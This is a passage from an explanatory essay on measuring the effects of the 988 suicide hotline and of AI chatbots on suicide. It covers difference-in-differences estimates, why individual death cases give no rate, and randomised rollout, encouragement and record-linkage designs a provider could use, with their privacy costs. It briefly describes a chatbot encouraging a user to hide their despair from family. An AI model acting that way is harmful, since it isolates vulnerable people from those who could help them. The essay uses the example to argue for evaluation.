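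Hansen, Kannan and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health*, tried to get around this problem. Instead of ranking states by how much their calls grew, which depends partly on what each state did after the launch, they ranked them by how many calls they had been failing to answer locally before it. States with large gaps had the most to gain from the new money. The researchers compared the change in those states with the change elsewhere:

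effect = (after − before in states with large gaps) − (after − before in states with small gaps)

States with large gaps answered many more calls, but their suicide rates didn't fall detectably further than other states' rates. The estimates were precise enough to rule out even modest short-run reductions. Both studies can be right, because a benefit that reached every state equally, such as a phone number people can remember, would cancel out when states are compared with each other. But Hansen and colleagues' result makes it harder to believe that the extra answered calls caused the difference between Patel's two groups of states.

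Across all ages, KFF reports that suicides not involving firearms have fallen every year since 2022, while firearm suicides have risen every year since 2019. A general improvement in the nation's mood should have lowered both. 988 may reach one group more than the other, or the groups may differ in age and circumstances in ways unrelated to crisis lines. Patel's totals combine the two groups, so forecasting each separately would be a useful test. Total suicides were roughly stable in provisional data for 2025, although use of 988 kept growing.

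Patel told The New York Times, in an article the Miami Herald ran as *Youth Suicides Declined After Creation of National Hotline*, that among young people "suicide mortality is lower than it would have been without the program". The evidence makes this plausible but doesn't establish it, because the forecast can't separate the effect of the 988 hotline from that of chatbots. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, four months after 988 began, and young people took it up quickly. The same forecast run from that date would show much the same gap, and someone could use it to credit chatbots with saving thousands of lives. That idea isn't absurd, since far more adults under 50 named generative AI than 988 as a possible source of support in a survey by Ueda-Ballmer.

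### Deaths after conversations with an AI

The public debate about chatbots mostly concerns individual deaths. Several families have sued AI companies, and journalists have described other cases, such as Sophie Rottenberg's. A single case can establish that an AI failed, and that is enough to justify fixing the fault. If a transcript shows a chatbot encouraging someone to hide their despair from their family, the chatbot failed, whether or not the person would have lived otherwise.

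Cases can also reveal problems evaluators hadn't thought to look for. ChatGPT recommended a crisis line to Sophie Rottenberg, so it would have met a criterion requiring only a referral. Her case suggests also testing whether a chatbot helps people confide in someone close to them.

The cases don't give a rate. Suppose 100 million Americans use a chatbot every week and die by suicide at the general rate of about 14 per 100,000 a year. Even if the chatbot has no effect, 14,000 of its users will die by suicide each year, most of them within days of a conversation. A 5% increase in risk would raise the number to 14,700, and a 5% reduction would lower it to 13,300. Reporters could find dozens of disturbing transcripts in any of these situations.

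Case reports are better evidence of cause when the outcome almost never happens without the suspected cause. Doctors discovered thalidomide's harm from a small number of babies because the limb defects it caused were extremely rare in other children. Suicide is rare, but it happens often enough without AI conversations that a death after one does not indicate that the conversation caused it.

Prevented deaths leave no cases to count. If the chatbot reduced the risk by 5%, it would prevent 700 deaths a year, but nobody could identify with certainty any of the people it saved. A count of known deaths can therefore only be evidence against a chatbot, even one that saves more people than it harms.

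### What an AI provider could do

A provider has an advantage over the 988 researchers because it decides who gets which model and when. It could release a changed model in stages, switching groups of users in random order over several months, and compare those who have it with those still waiting. Gould's team studied counsellor training in a similar way. Suppose bad outcomes fall from 30 to 24 per 1,000 among users who have been switched, and from 30 to 27 among those waiting. The reduction attributed to the new model is then 3 per 1,000, rather than the full 6.

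This assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is likely if the provider switches many groups in random order and less likely if it switches a few countries in an order chosen for business reasons. The comparison ends once everyone has the new model, so it works best for outcomes that appear within weeks. The risk to privacy can be very low if the provider releases the model region by region and uses published death counts, because nobody has to identify a user. But if the affected users account for 5% of a region's suicides and the new model prevents a tenth of those, a region with 1,000 suicides will have five fewer, which is far too few to notice. A provider should never delay the repair of a dangerous fault for a comparison.

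If two versions both meet the safety criteria, the provider can randomly assign each user to one and keep them on it. This removes confounding by indication, because Ana's despair doesn't affect which version she gets. The main assumption is that the provider learns about outcomes equally well in both groups. Another is that few users switch versions by opening a second account. Even a perfect trial would show only which version is better, not whether either is better than no chatbot. Reger and colleagues' trial had the same limit, because it randomised who signed the caring letters but not who received them.

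Random assignment needs no new personal data, but measuring the outcome does, and the provider has to keep a record of which distressed users got which version. The provider would also be experimenting on people when they are vulnerable. It would be better to ask users well in advance whether they are willing to take part in research, and to let an outside ethics committee decide what is acceptable, than to rely on a line in the terms of service.

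Some features, such as OpenAI's Trusted Contact, have to remain voluntary. The provider can still choose at random who sees an invitation to use one, while leaving it open to everybody. Comparing users with non-users would be misleading, because people with a friend to nominate are probably safer already. Comparing everyone who was invited with everyone who wasn't avoids this, and dividing by the difference in use gives the effect on people who took up the feature because of the invitation:

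effect of the feature = difference in outcome / difference in use

Suppose 30% of invited users nominate a contact, compared with 10% of the others, and bad outcomes occur in 2.8% and 3.0% of the two groups. The feature then lowers the risk by 0.2 / 0.2 = 1 percentage point for people who nominate a contact only because they were invited. This assumes that the invitation affects outcomes only through the feature and discourages nobody from using it. If the invitation alone reminds a user to ring her sister, the estimate will wrongly include the benefit of that call. If it makes her suspect that someone is watching her, she may stop confiding in the chatbot. The privacy risks include a record of who uses a feature meant for people at risk, and they extend to the nominated contact, who never agreed to be part of a study.

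To count deaths, hospital visits or treatment, the provider would need users' permission to link their accounts to health records. This design has the greatest privacy risk of the four because it links a person's legal name to the fact that they talked to an AI about suicide. A thief or a court order could expose that link. To reduce this risk, the provider could give an independent research body only each person's name, date of birth and a random study number, keep the conversations separate, and receive only totals for each group.

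Linkage with consent can mislead because people who agree often differ from those who refuse. In the military study by Hooper and colleagues, 36% of the service members invited to a long-term health study took part. Their death rate, adjusted for age and sex, was 78.0 per 100,000 a year, compared with 121.4 among those who didn't take part. The provider should therefore ask for consent first and then assign versions at random, so that the two groups are alike even if neither is typical. Without random assignment, it would have death rates after a conversation but no comparable group to judge them against.

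Detecting a one-quarter fall in suicides among people at the veterans' level of risk would take 73,500 people per group. If 36% of users agreed, the provider would have to ask about 204,000 per group, and more if those who agreed were at lower risk than the rest. It would then have to wait a year or two for the death records.
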